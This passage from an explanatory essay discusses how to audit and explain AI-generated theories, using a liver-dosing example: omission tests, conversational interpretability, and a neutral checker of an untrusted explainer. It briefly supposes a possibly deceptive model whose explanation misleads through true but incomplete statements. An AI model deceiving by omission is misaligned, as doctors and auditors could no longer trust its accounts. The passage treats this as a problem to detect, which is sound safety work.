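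To test whether a summary leaves out anything important, researchers could hide known dangers in a copy of the theory, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts. The system would summarise the altered copy, and readers who didn't know what was hidden would search for the dangers. If they missed 10 out of 200, the researchers could estimate that the summary loses about 5% of such dangers. But the estimate might not apply to kinds of danger that nobody thought to plant.

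Another test is to delete every line of the theory that the summary doesn't reflect, then have a program repeat a large set of decisions using the shortened version. Any decision that changes reveals an omission in the summary. The program should also search for cases where the two versions' decisions differ most, since an ordinary sample would contain few rare dangers.

### Explanation as a conversation

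*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should explain itself through conversation, as a good teacher would. Unlike a fixed summary, a conversation can adapt to what the user already knows. The model would keep track of what the user understands, volunteer clarifications and introduce ideas slightly beyond what the user could work out alone. For example, a chess system could discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then design puzzles that teach a new concept step by step.

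For the liver theory, such a system could detect that a doctor assumes drug levels always rise in proportion to the dose, and correct that assumption before explaining anything else. At the end, it could write a report of the session so that other people could check what the doctor had learned.

Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may give an incomplete explanation, which makes it less suitable for high-stakes safety work on a model that might be deceptive. Conversations are also hard to evaluate because the user's replies shape the explanation, so two people may receive very different accounts of the same theory.

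The Scientist AI could check part of such a conversation. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates explanations doesn't have to be trustworthy as long as a neutral component assesses its statements. That would help with false statements but not with omissions. An explanation of the two-theory example could contain only true sentences about age and alcohol and never mention the four variants.

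### What these methods can be used for

These methods work well for a single decision. A doctor could read the 20 premises behind a recommended dose, see which exceptions nearly applied, and ask what would happen if a few facts about the patient were different. Mistakes elsewhere in the theory wouldn't matter for this patient unless they affected the prediction. The doctor would still need evidence that the premises were true.

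They can also help with a known hazard. A hospital worried about liver damage can set a limit on the risk, search for patients whose risk exceeds it, and test whether the summaries preserve the warnings. How much reassurance this gives depends on how thorough the search is and whether the theory includes the relevant biology.

Questions alone can't rule out an unknown flaw, because a different theory could give an auditor the same answers and be wrong about the next case. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that after finite training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare questions. A regulator could therefore limit where people may use the theory. If auditors had questioned it only about adults on ordinary doses, doctors would need a new audit before using it for newborns.
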